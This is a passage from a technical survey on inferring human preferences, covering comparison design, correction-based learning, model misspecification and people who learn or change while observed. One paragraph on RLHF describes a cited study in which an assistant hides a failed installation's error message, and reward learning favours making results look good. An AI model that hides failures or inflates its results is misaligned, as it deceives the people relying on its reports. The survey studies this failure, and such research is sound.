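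For d items, the lowest total squared error that any design can guarantee is of the order of d²/n. Comparing every pair equally often achieves this, and so does a star, which compares every other item with one central item. A chain, which compares each item only with its neighbours, has an error of at least the order of d³/n. The errors along the chain add up, so the estimated gap between its two ends is very uncertain. With 100 items of nearly equal reward, a chain needs about 34 times as many comparisons for the same error as a design that compares every pair equally often, and a star needs about twice as many.

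These results treat the size of the reward gaps as fixed. If the items are far apart in reward, a chain that runs in order of preference helps by keeping every comparison fairly close. This is why the detour through B helped with the β = 3 person.

The star also depends on the Bradley–Terry formula. Two items that both usually beat the central item are never compared directly, so the learner has to infer their order from how often each one wins. This works only if a bigger gap in reward means more wins. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that a connected graph is enough for models like Bradley–Terry, but that without such a formula, no amount of data gives reliable estimates in the worst case if a large share of the items are never compared with one another. Comparing every pair avoids this problem, and for items of nearly equal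 reward it also takes fewer comparisons than a star to reach the same accuracy.

### Questions near indifference

The learner can also create a close comparison by adding a payment of known worth to the less attractive option. Suppose it knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the gap between A and C (A's reward minus C's) lies between −2 and 2. It offers a choice between A alone and C with a payment worth x. A person who never errs takes A if the gap is larger than x, so each answer can halve the range of possible gaps.

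With true rewards of 1 and −1, the learner offers payments of 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and she takes A every time. After five questions the gap must be between 1.875 and 2, a range narrower than 0.2. Three more questions would make it narrower than 0.02. The number of questions grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

This search is unreliable if she makes Boltzmann mistakes. The chance that all five answers are right is 31% at β = 3 and 12% at β = 1, because she answers the later questions almost at random. A wrong answer near the end does little harm, but one near the beginning discards the half of the range that contains the true value. The final estimate is off by at least 0.5 with probability 22% at β = 3 and 60% at β = 1.

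A learner that expects mistakes has to ask many questions and fit the model to all the answers. Payments still help. These are the numbers of questions for a standard error of 0.1:

| Payment added to C | Gap that remains | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 950 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 1 | 510 | 250 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 430 | 75 |
| 2 | 0 | 400 | 44 |

The right payment reduces the number of questions by a factor of about 100 at β = 3 and by a little more than half at β = 1. The more consistent person is now much faster to learn from, because she is sensitive to small differences and the learner can offer her choices that differ only slightly.

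The right payment equals the gap that the learner is trying to find, so the learner has to search for it. Suppose it first asks five questions at each of the payments 0, 1, 2 and 3. These 20 answers give a standard error of about 0.25 at β = 3 and 0.5 at β = 1, which is small enough to choose payments for the remaining questions. In total, the learner needs about 65 questions at β = 3 and 430 at β = 1. The search therefore adds few questions here, although it would add more if the starting range were much wider.

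Choosing good questions does not change the convergence rate for a Boltzmann chooser, who makes more mistakes as the options get closer. Halving the standard error still takes four times as many answers, whatever the payment. The rate is faster for someone who picks the worse option 5% of the time however close the options are. If the learner asks her each of the five halving questions three times and takes the majority answer, it needs 15 questions and gets all five steps right 96% of the time. The number of questions she must answer grows roughly with the logarithm of the precision required. Whether people become less reliable as options get closer therefore matters more than any refinement of the search.

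Looking for questions that the person answers each way half the time has another danger. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a maximally random answer may carry almost no information about the rewards, because someone who isn't paying attention also answers each way half the time. Near indifference, the information in an answer is proportional to β². The paper finds a sixfold difference in this kind of sensitivity between evaluators, which would mean a 36-fold difference in how many answers they have to give.

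Response times could provide some of the missing information about how strong a preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds them through the EZ diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by enough. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the time the person takes keeps getting shorter as the gap between the options grows, even when the choice is nearly certain. If this model were exactly right and its other parameters were known, plain comparisons of A and C would need only about 530 answers at β = 1 and 130 at β = 3. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly uses response times to rank whole comparisons by strength of preference.

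### Choosing comparisons to settle a ranking

Zhu and colleagues suggest that an active learner should compare the pairs that its past data cover worst. This suits the goal of estimating every reward accurately. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this approach is wasteful if the goal is only to identify the better option in each pair. The data may show clearly that one option has a higher reward while leaving the size of the gap very uncertain. Their greedy method uses the confidence interval for each gap to choose the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most before it excluded zero.

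They give an example with d unrelated pairs, where one has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A method that reduces uncertainty everywhere gives every pair as many labels as the hardest one needs, so it uses on the order of d/ε² labels in total. The greedy method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

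An accurate ranking may not be worth the labels needed to resolve near-ties. If A and B differ by 0.01, establishing which is better takes a very large number of labels, and choosing the wrong one loses only 0.01 each time. Zhao and Jun reject the usual measure, the reward lost by picking the wrong best option, because a learner can score perfectly on it without being able to tell the second-best option from the third. Their objection is fair, but their own measure treats an error about a near-tie as just as bad as an error about a disastrous option. A learner that will act on what it learns should stop asking about a pair once the possible loss is too small to matter.

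Zhao and Jun's strongest guarantee is for a more elaborate algorithm. The main term of its label count matches a lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant. Part of that constant depends on how predictable the answers are, and this part is about 1.2 for the β = 1 person and about 51 for the β = 3 person. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase. For the three pairs at β = 1, with a 5% chance of failure, the formula for this phase gives about 190,000 comparisons, although a few dozen would normally be enough to settle the ranking. The algorithm must also repeat its later questions at the end, because its confidence bound does not allow for questions chosen using earlier answers. The greedy method needs neither the warm-up nor the repeated questions, and it did better than existing methods in Zhao and Jun's experiments, but they prove its advantage only for examples like the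 one with the single hard pair.

Active choice can also make the learned preferences less accurate if the answers come from a stand-in for the person. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers the case where the stand-in is a language model. Suppose the model is too generous to long responses on one topic and too harsh on another. These errors may cancel over a random sample of comparisons, but not if the learner concentrates its questions on one of the topics.

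### Choosing whole tasks

Amin and colleagues apply the halving search to complete tasks. As before, the person never errs and maximises a known task reward plus her own reward θ. One reference state has a reward of zero, and the others have rewards between −1 and 1.

In every other state the learner gives her two actions, to stay there forever or to move to the reference state. She stays if her own reward for the state plus the task reward is positive. The learner sets the task reward so that she stays if her own reward is in the upper half of its remaining range and moves if it is in the lower half. One demonstration of her policy then halves the range for all these states at once.

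The number of demonstrations is therefore of the order of log(1/ε), regardless of how many states there are. With 1,000 states, four demonstrations narrow the range of every reward to 0.125. But each demonstration shows what she would do in every state, and the four together contain 3,996 separate answers. Counting them as four makes the method look less demanding than it would be for her.

Most learners can't design their environment. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a learner that doesn't know where actions lead and has to travel to a state before it can learn about it. An expert recommends actions along the way. The learner needs to know both where actions lead and what the expert recommends, because an expert who prefers treasure to a carrot may still recommend the path to the carrot if the treasure is very hard to reach.

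Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a confidence interval for the reward of each action in each state and plans routes to where its uncertainty is greatest. Its full version also works out how much each route would reduce the uncertainty, and ignores behaviour that it can already tell is not optimal. With S states, A actions, H steps and rewards of at most R, the worst-case number of samples is of the order of

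H⁵ · R² · S · A / ε²

ignoring logarithmic factors. Lindner and colleagues get the same order for a learner that can sample any state at will and does so uniformly, so having to travel doesn't worsen the bound. They also derive a bound that is smaller when the best actions are clearly better than the rest, and AceIRL did much better than simpler exploration in their simulations. The error still falls like 1/√n, however, because the learner has to estimate where actions lead from random outcomes.

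### When life asks the questions

Ordinary decisions are sometimes informative enough to learn preferences from. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so the probability at which the doctor starts treating patients shows how she weighs the two mistakes. If every case is clear-cut, she makes the same decisions whatever the value of c, so c can't be inferred from them.

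If the doctor follows this rule without error, finding c to within ε takes on the order of 1/(p_c · ε) decisions, where p_c measures how often cases with a probability near c come up. The observer has to wait for cases just above and just below the threshold.

The running example has the same structure. Suppose a person who never errs chooses between B and gambles that yield A with some probability and C otherwise. If that probability is drawn uniformly at random, locating her break-even point to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 72 gambles. A learner that picks the gambles needs four. For an accuracy of 0.005, the numbers are 736 and seven. When answers are error-free, learning from random questions is slower than learning from chosen ones, but faster than learning from any questions with Boltzmann answers, where the number needed for accuracy ε grows like 1/ε².

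### Learning from corrections

Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. In each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy is within ε of the best one for the person, she accepts it. Otherwise it counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates what she would have done. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes over any sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary chooses.

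Each policy has a list x of d numbers, such as the share of time it spends in each state, and its value is the dot product of x with the sum of θ and the task reward. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains every θ it has not ruled out. It acts as if θ were the ellipsoid's centre, c.

Suppose it makes a mistake by choosing x when the person would choose x*. By the learner's own calculation with c, x was at least as good as x*. By the person's true θ, x* is better by more than ε. Subtracting one inequality from the other removes the task reward and leaves

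(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε

The truth therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre, so the learner can discard the other half. It then encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid.

The new ellipsoid is more than half the size of the old one because it bulges out around the half that is left. In two dimensions, half a disc fits into an ellipse with 77% of the disc's area. In 100 dimensions, each cut removes only about 0.5% of the volume. In d dimensions, a cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), so the volume always shrinks, but it shrinks more slowly when there are more numbers to learn.

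It can't shrink for ever. A cut never removes a candidate that is within ε/2 of the truth in every coordinate, so the ellipsoid always has some minimum volume. Comparing this with its starting volume shows that the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, which is of the order of d² · log(d/ε). One factor of d comes from the range of volumes and the other from the slow shrinking. For d = 2 and ε = 0.1 the limit is 48 mistakes, and for d = 100 it is about 121,000.

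Amin and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee fewer than the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes. Their adversary takes the coordinates of θ one at a time and sets a task whose correct answer depends on whether that coordinate is in the upper or lower half of its remaining range. Any learner gets about half of these tasks wrong. Each round of d tasks halves every range and produces about d/2 mistakes, and about log(1/ε) rounds are possible. The ellipsoid method's upper bound is larger by roughly a factor of d, so a better algorithm may exist.

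The guarantee holds only if every correction is right. If the β = 3 person makes corrections by choosing from the full menu, about one in 20 is wrong, and a wrong correction can make the learner discard the half that contains the truth.

Amin and colleagues relax a different assumption, that each correction reveals a complete policy. In their more realistic version, the person demonstrates a single course of events, starting from the state where the system went wrong, because a demonstration from the start of the task might never reach that state. Since one course of events depends partly on luck, the learner waits for a batch of mistakes before each cut. The limit on mistakes then grows like d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so it no longer depends only logarithmically on ε.

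### Few mistakes, unknown preferences

A learner that has stopped making mistakes may still have learnt little about the person's preferences. While every task offers her the full menu, a system that has learnt to pick A makes no more mistakes, even though it can't determine how she ranks B and C. If A runs out after ten years, the system may make its next mistake then. Mistake bounds, like limits on mind changes, don't restrict when the remaining mistakes occur.

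Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could make the learner err again, its estimate is within ε of the truth in every coordinate. But a learner that can't choose its tasks can't bring about that condition, and a long run without mistakes isn't evidence that the condition holds.

They find a partial solution for the case where the environment is fixed and the learner can choose only the task rewards. On the order of d² · log(d/ε) tasks can then be enough to identify θ, with an accuracy that depends on how much the available policies differ. If all the policies are alike in some respect, the learner can't tell from the person's behaviour how much she cares about it. For example, if all of a commuter's routes take the same time, her choice of route doesn't show how much she values her time.

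### What each unit costs

Demonstrations, answers and mistakes burden a person to different degrees, so a method that needs fewer of one does not necessarily burden her less overall. Demonstrations may add almost no burden if they record what she was going to do anyway, while questions take up her time. At β = 3, estimating the gap between A and C takes about 65 questions with payments or 4,730 choices from the menu, so asking is worthwhile if a question is less of a burden than about 73 recorded choices. At β = 1, it takes 430 questions or 1,260 choices, so a question can be no more of a burden than about three choices.

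Questions also differ in how long they take to answer and how accurate the answers are. In seven tasks that Shah and colleagues gave to online workers, pairwise comparisons always took less time than numerical scores, and in six of the seven they contained fewer errors. A question with a carefully adjusted payment probably takes longer than a plain comparison, which would reduce its advantage. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge options differently when they are described in the abstract than when they face them in life, so answers to artificial questions could be systematically off, and collecting more answers would not correct this.

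How serious a mistake is depends on what the system was doing, but a mistake bound counts a slightly slow route and a wrong medicine equally, as long as both errors exceed ε. The bound also leaves out the work of supervision, since the person has to check every proposal, including the good ones.

Suppose a system will choose for someone who never errs, from menus that contain at least two of the options A, B and C. If it first asks about all three pairs, it makes no mistakes. If it starts with a guess and relies on corrections, it asks no questions but makes up to three mistakes. Relying on corrections is fine for ordering lunch, where a mistake is little worse than a question, but for medicines it would be much better to ask first.

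## Checking the assumed model of the person

All the counts of choices, questions and corrections so far assume that the learner has the right model of how the person chooses. Statisticians call a model that doesn't match the person misspecified. A learner with a misspecified model can converge as fast as one with the right model, or faster, but to the wrong reward function.

### Fast convergence to the wrong number

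The learner from the earlier example assumes β = 1 while watching the β = 3 person. Its estimate of the gap between A and B converges to 3, but the true gap is 1. The table shows the 95% confidence interval it would typically report.

| Choices observed | Interval for the gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 to 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 to 3.1 |

After 100 choices the interval excludes the true value, and more data narrow it around a wrong value. Villin and colleagues find the same effect in tasks with several steps. A wrong β multiplies the inferred reward by the ratio of the true β to the assumed one, and more demonstrations do not correct this error.

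Since the ranking and the ratios of the gaps are still right, the harm comes when the learner has to weigh A against something whose reward it already knows. Suppose A costs 2 more than B and is worth 1 more to the person, but the learner thinks it is worth 3 more. The learner then buys A every time, and she loses 1 on each purchase.

Assuming too high a β makes a method look fast. A learner that assumes β = 6 halves its estimate of every gap, but it also halves the standard error. Its standard error for the gap between A and B falls to 0.1 after about 62 choices, whereas a learner with the correct β needs 250. On a benchmark that measured only how soon estimates settle, the learner with the wrong β would appear four times as fast.

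Other mistakes also distort the ratios. Suppose the β = 3 person picks at random once in a hundred choices because her attention lapses, and the learner uses the correct β but doesn't account for these lapses. She now picks C 0.57% of the time instead of 0.24%, so the estimated gap between A and C converges to 1.71 instead of 2. This estimate also converges sooner, reaching a standard error of 0.1 after about 1,970 choices instead of 4,730. The estimated gap between A and B hardly changes, so the learner calculates a break-even probability of 0.43 instead of 0.5. It will therefore accept a gamble with a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of C, which is worse for her than B.

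A mistake about the menu can even reverse the ranking. If A is sold out on half the days and the learner doesn't know it, the β = 3 person chooses B 50% of the time and A 47.5%, so the learner concludes that she likes B best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, which found that wrong assumptions about the available options can be catastrophic in some cases.

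### Separating what people want from how they err

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both a person's rewards and her way of choosing. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her biases. It assumes the learner knows her policy exactly, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of data.

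Any reward function can explain any policy, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the rewards are. A person who always takes A may want A and choose well, may want C and always pick what she wants least, or may have no preference and take A out of habit. The Boltzmann model has the same problem if β can be negative. Rewards of −1, 0 and 1 with β = −3 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with β = 3, so even the ranking depends on assuming that β is positive.

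When the model of the person is correct, observing them in a second environment can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. It doesn't help here, because a planner can account for behaviour in any number of environments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, whatever policy a system follows, its loss under some reward function compatible with the behaviour is at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

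One might hope to exclude the strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a program for any compatible pair is at most slightly shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
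2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest.
3. A realistic account needs information that the policy does not contain. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number that someone has just seen affects what she will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

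The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. A separate result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes very little code, so favouring simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Both results assume a programming language in which these operations are short, which seems reasonable.

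People infer each other's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A learner needs such assumptions too, and researchers who have replied to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument differ mainly in which assumptions they give the learner.

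Some researchers assume that people are rational apart from a few known biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Others vary β, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that set it by the type of feedback or the person's expertise. The paper objects that adjusting β for a whole scenario also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias.

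Extra data can help if the learner knows how to interpret them. Suppose the person can have A, or B with a payment worth 2. If her rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and β = 3, she takes the payment 95% of the time. If the rewards are reversed and β = −3, she almost never takes it. One such choice is nearly enough to tell the two explanations apart. But this assumes that she wants money and makes the same kind of errors about it as about A and B, which her behaviour cannot establish.

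A more ambitious reply is to learn the planner itself. Rohin Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from many similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports their conclusion that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. A more recent attempt, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), builds attention into the model of how people plan. Skalse notes that learning a model from data or adding findings from psychology may make it more accurate, but argues that neither will realistically remove all misspecification. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

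### How much a small error costs

If every model of a person is somewhat wrong, it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error as the average log ratio between the probabilities of the person's choices under her real policy and under the model. They measure the reward function's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

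They first show that, for any data set with continuous actions, they can construct a person who is as close to the model as one likes but for whom the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. In their example, an action is a number from 0 to 1, and a single parameter determines whether low or high numbers are better. The learner sees one action, the number 1, and infers that the person prefers high numbers. She actually prefers low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that she seldom picks a number in it, so overall she behaves almost exactly as the model predicts.

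This person's bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the data. A new sample of her behaviour would probably not show it, so the construction is a weak reason to expect problems in practice.

Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · model error

This bound uses the model error averaged over the situations the person meets. It requires strong log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if an option becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

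Even the person with occasional lapses violates the condition, because her probability of picking C never falls below 0.33%, however bad C is. When the condition holds, the multiplier 2/c can be large. For an exact Boltzmann chooser with the running example's rewards, it is at least 17 at β = 1 and at least 64 at β = 3.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence for optimism. The first set used three 8-by-4 grids in which a goal was worth 3, a nearer waypoint was worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner assumed the person was unbiased and had to infer the value of the goal, which could lie between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the risk of unintended moves and people who cared too little about the future. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

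They found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner had to infer where the player was trying to land. They made each estimate from 10,000 observations and repeated it with ten samples. Some simulated players misjudged the engine's power, and others had not finished learning the game. To test real behaviour, they collected games from ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The reward error fell as the model improved.

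These results are encouraging for tasks with one unknown number, the only kind tested. The test with human data also pooled ten people into one policy and moved the model straight towards it. Researchers who improve a model of a real person don't know that person's true policy, and correcting one bias could make the errors from another worse.

### Which deviations each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which kinds of misspecification are harmless with unlimited data. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies as the true one does, and their weaker standard requires only that the two functions have the same optimal policies.

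| Assumed model | Deviations that preserve the ranking of policies | Deviations that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| The person never errs | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice | A wrong β | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong weight on variety | Some, with no simple description |

The earlier examples fit this table. The learner with the wrong β ranks every gamble correctly. The person with lapses still picks A most often, so the learner identifies her favourite but misjudges some gambles. When A is sold out half the time without the learner knowing, she no longer appears to pick it most often, and the learner fails to identify even her favourite.

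The table is for a learner that knows how the environment works and how much the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is wrong about either, none of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, their 2024 follow-up, shows that however small the mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give at least nearly correct preferences.

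The commuter from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Her discount factor is 0.5, but suppose the learner assumes 0.51. Potential shaping with a potential of −1,000 at the office then gives these rewards:

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, travel to the office | −1 | −511 |
| At the office, stay | 2 | 492 |
| At the office, travel home | −1 | 999 |

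With a discount factor of 0.51, the two columns predict the same behaviour, so the learner may settle on either. With the true factor of 0.5, the shaped rewards make it best to leave the office and stay at home, which is the opposite of what she wants.

The example needs rewards of nearly 1,000 to describe someone whose real rewards lie between −1 and 2. A learner that penalises large rewards would avoid this problem. The follow-up paper suggests restricting the candidate reward functions in a similar way, but the restriction must not exclude the true one.

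The paper also proves that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a small STARC error after a small change in behaviour. For example, someone with β = 1 and rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 for options A, B and C picks them 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% of the time, and a tiny bias could reverse that order. STARC counts the reversal as the largest possible error because it ignores the size of the rewards. With only these three options, though, the mistake reduces her reward by at most 0.02 per choice.

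The two pairs of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, and they measure error by ordinary distance. The follow-up paper criticises both choices, and its own theorems cover the worst case over a very large set of reward functions. Together, the results suggest that improving the model of the person helps when there are few unknown rewards and the learner knows the discount factor and the environment well, and that there is no general guarantee otherwise.

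### False beliefs and hidden outcomes

A person's beliefs also influence her choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who compares two short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Each step has a reward of −1. In the first clip the robot takes one step to the left edge of the grid, and in the second it takes two steps towards the treasure. A learner that adds up the rewards within each clip predicts that she will prefer the first, because its total is −1 and the second's is −2. But she may well prefer the second because she expects the robot to reach the treasure sooner.

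If she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, she will prefer the first clip. A learning method that has a correct model of the grid, and assumes that she has the same model, will infer that she likes the left edge, and more comparisons will only strengthen that wrong inference.

Marklund and Van Roy propose adding a second unknown to the model: V, the person's own estimate of what will follow a given state. A clip's score is the sum of its rewards plus V of its final state. Two clips that end in the same state have the same V, so her choice between them depends only on the rewards. Comparing clips with different endings then reveals V. They prove that this recovers the right preferences even if her beliefs are false, as long as she imagines every future by the same rule and expects a clip's effects to fade eventually. The method must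 estimate an extra number for every state, which normally requires more comparisons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a related approach by Gong and Zhang, which jointly infers the person's rewards and her beliefs about how actions work.

Sometimes the person can't see the outcome at all. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns a reward function from people's comparisons and then optimises it. In one example, an assistant fails to install some software. The person values this result at −4 if she can see the error message, but at +1 if the assistant hides it. With unlimited comparisons, the learner converges to how good results look to her. Lang and colleagues prove that when optimising this learned reward leads to a worse policy than optimising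 the true reward would, the system makes her overestimate its results more than the better policy would, gives up some of what she values to make a good impression, or does both.

Knowing what she believes solves only part of the problem. Suppose B and C come in identical boxes and she thinks a box contains B with probability 0.9, so she values a box at 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · (−1) = −0.1. An ordinary learner gives both B and C a reward of −0.1. A learner that knows her belief can infer only that 0.9 · r(B) + 0.1 · r(C) = −0.1, with A's reward fixed at 1. Rewards of 0 for B and −1 for C satisfy this equation, but so do rewards of about −0.11 for B and 0 for C, which put C above B. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears in some cases but can allow arbitrarily large losses in others.

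### Testing the model on new tasks

Predicting held-out choices is a good test only if they come from different tasks than the choices used to fit the model. The learner that wrongly assumes β = 1 predicts further choices from the full menu perfectly. But when the β = 3 person is offered either A or B with a payment worth 2, she chooses A 5% of the time, while the learner predicts 73%. Four such questions are usually enough to reveal the mistake, because she has an 82% chance of choosing B with the payment all four times, and the learner's model gives that outcome a probability of 0.5%.

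Smaller menus test a different part of the model. A learner trained on the full menu predicts that the person with lapses will pick B over C 90% of the time, but she does so 95% of the time. This difference reaches two standard errors after about 150 answers. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance which errors matter and how many held-out choices they need to detect them.

Another check is to estimate the rewards separately from two environments, such as ordinary days and strike days, and see whether the results agree wherever the data determine them. An evaluator can also vary the assumptions and see whether the recommendation changes. In the running example, the choice between B and a gamble is the same for every positive assumed β, but the decision to pay 2 more for A depends on whether the assumed β is above or below 1.5, so a system that isn't sure of β should ask before it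 buys.

Passing these tests shows that the planner and the reward function together predict the person well, but the learner may still have divided them incorrectly, since Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair makes the same predictions in every task. The evaluator still has to state and defend an assumption such as "she usually picks what she prefers".

A test can also fail because the person has changed since the learner collected its data, even if the model of errors was right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on learning from uncertain or error-prone people assumes that the way they choose stays fixed.

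## When people learn, change or react while being observed

The guarantees depend on several assumptions about the data stream, the sequence of situations and choices that the learner receives. One is that the person's way of choosing stays fixed. The table lists five of these assumptions, with results that depend on each.

| Assumption | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences stay the same | Every guarantee that an estimate converges to her preferences |
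| She keeps choosing in the same way | The counts of choices and comparisons for a Boltzmann chooser |
| Her choices are independent of one another | Kalavasis and colleagues' exponential rates, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate |
| Every relevant situation eventually comes up | Gold's identification in the limit, and Chambers and colleagues' convergence to the true preference |
| She doesn't react to the learner | The counts for payments, chosen tasks and corrections |

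Real people violate all five assumptions. Some violations only slow the learner down, while others change what its estimate converges to or leave it with no fixed value to converge to.

### Dependent choices and missing situations

One experience can influence many later choices. The second experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested this on 199 people, 100 of whom did a classification task with help from a biased AI system. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes the task as a simulated medical diagnosis that people could do well unaided, and reports that those who had worked with the biased system kept copying its errors after the help stopped. The task had right answers, so this is evidence about judgement rather than preference, but habits of taste could affect the data in the same way.

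Suppose the β = 1 person repeats her last choice 80% of the time without thinking, and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula. In the long run she picks each option as often as before, so the estimated rewards still converge to the true ones. But a run of repeats gives little more information than a single choice, so the variance of the estimate is nine times as large. Reducing the standard error of the gap between A and C to 0.1 takes about 11,300 choices instead of 1,260. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, but a learner that treats the choices as independent will compute confidence intervals only a third as wide as they should be.

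Missing situations do more harm, because waiting doesn't help. Most people see only a small part of what they could choose from, partly because of their own earlier choices. Someone who has one bad meal at a restaurant may never go back, so her later choices won't show whether she would have liked the other dishes. A recommender system can also hide options, if it stops showing a user whatever it expects her to dislike. Gold's guarantee doesn't apply in any of these cases.

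### Copying someone who is still learning

People also get better at choosing. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell ask what a system can infer from someone who is still finding out what she likes. In one example, a film recommender's user tries several genres before deciding she enjoys thrillers most. She receives a reward after each choice, but the system, or observer, sees only her choices.

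They consider two kinds of person. One is a no-regret learner. Her regret after T choices is the total reward she could have earned by always taking the best option, minus what she did earn. If her regret is at most f(T), and f(T) grows more slowly than T, her average regret per choice goes to zero.

An observer can find such a person's best option by copying her. At each step it names whatever she chose last, so from the second step on, its loss equals her loss one step earlier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the arbitrary first guess loses at most 1. The observer's total loss is therefore at most

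1 + f(T)

If the rewards of A, B and C in the running example are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0, and f(T) = √T, the observer loses at most 101 in total over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice. In a task with several states, the observer copies her last action in the current state, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of states.

The bound limits a total, so the observer's latest guess may still be wrong. If the person tries C again at the 10,000th choice, the observer will name C next. An observer that must give a single answer can name the option the person has chosen most often. With three options, this option makes up at least a third of her choices. If it were B or C, each of those choices would add at least 0.5 to her regret, so her regret after T choices would be at least T/6, which is more than √T once T exceeds 36. From the 37th choice on, the most common option must therefore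 be A.

Copying doesn't require a model of how the person learns, but it identifies only her favourite option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no observer can recover the full reward function of every no-regret learner. Suppose someone with three options takes A every time. She has no regret if A's reward is 1 and the other two are 0. She also has none if all three rewards are ⅓, since she is then indifferent and could keep taking A out of habit. The observer sees the same data in both cases. The Euclidean distance between the two reward functions is 0.82, so at every step the observer's estimate is at least 0.41 away from one of them. Its total error over T steps therefore grows in proportion to T for at least one of the two cases.

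The same is true if we measure the largest error in any single reward, or the error in the Boltzmann policy computed from the estimate. At β = 1, she would pick A 58% of the time under the rewards 1, 0 and 0, and 33% of the time under the equal rewards.

Knowing that someone is a learner therefore doesn't help by itself. A no-regret learner may explore, but nothing obliges her to.

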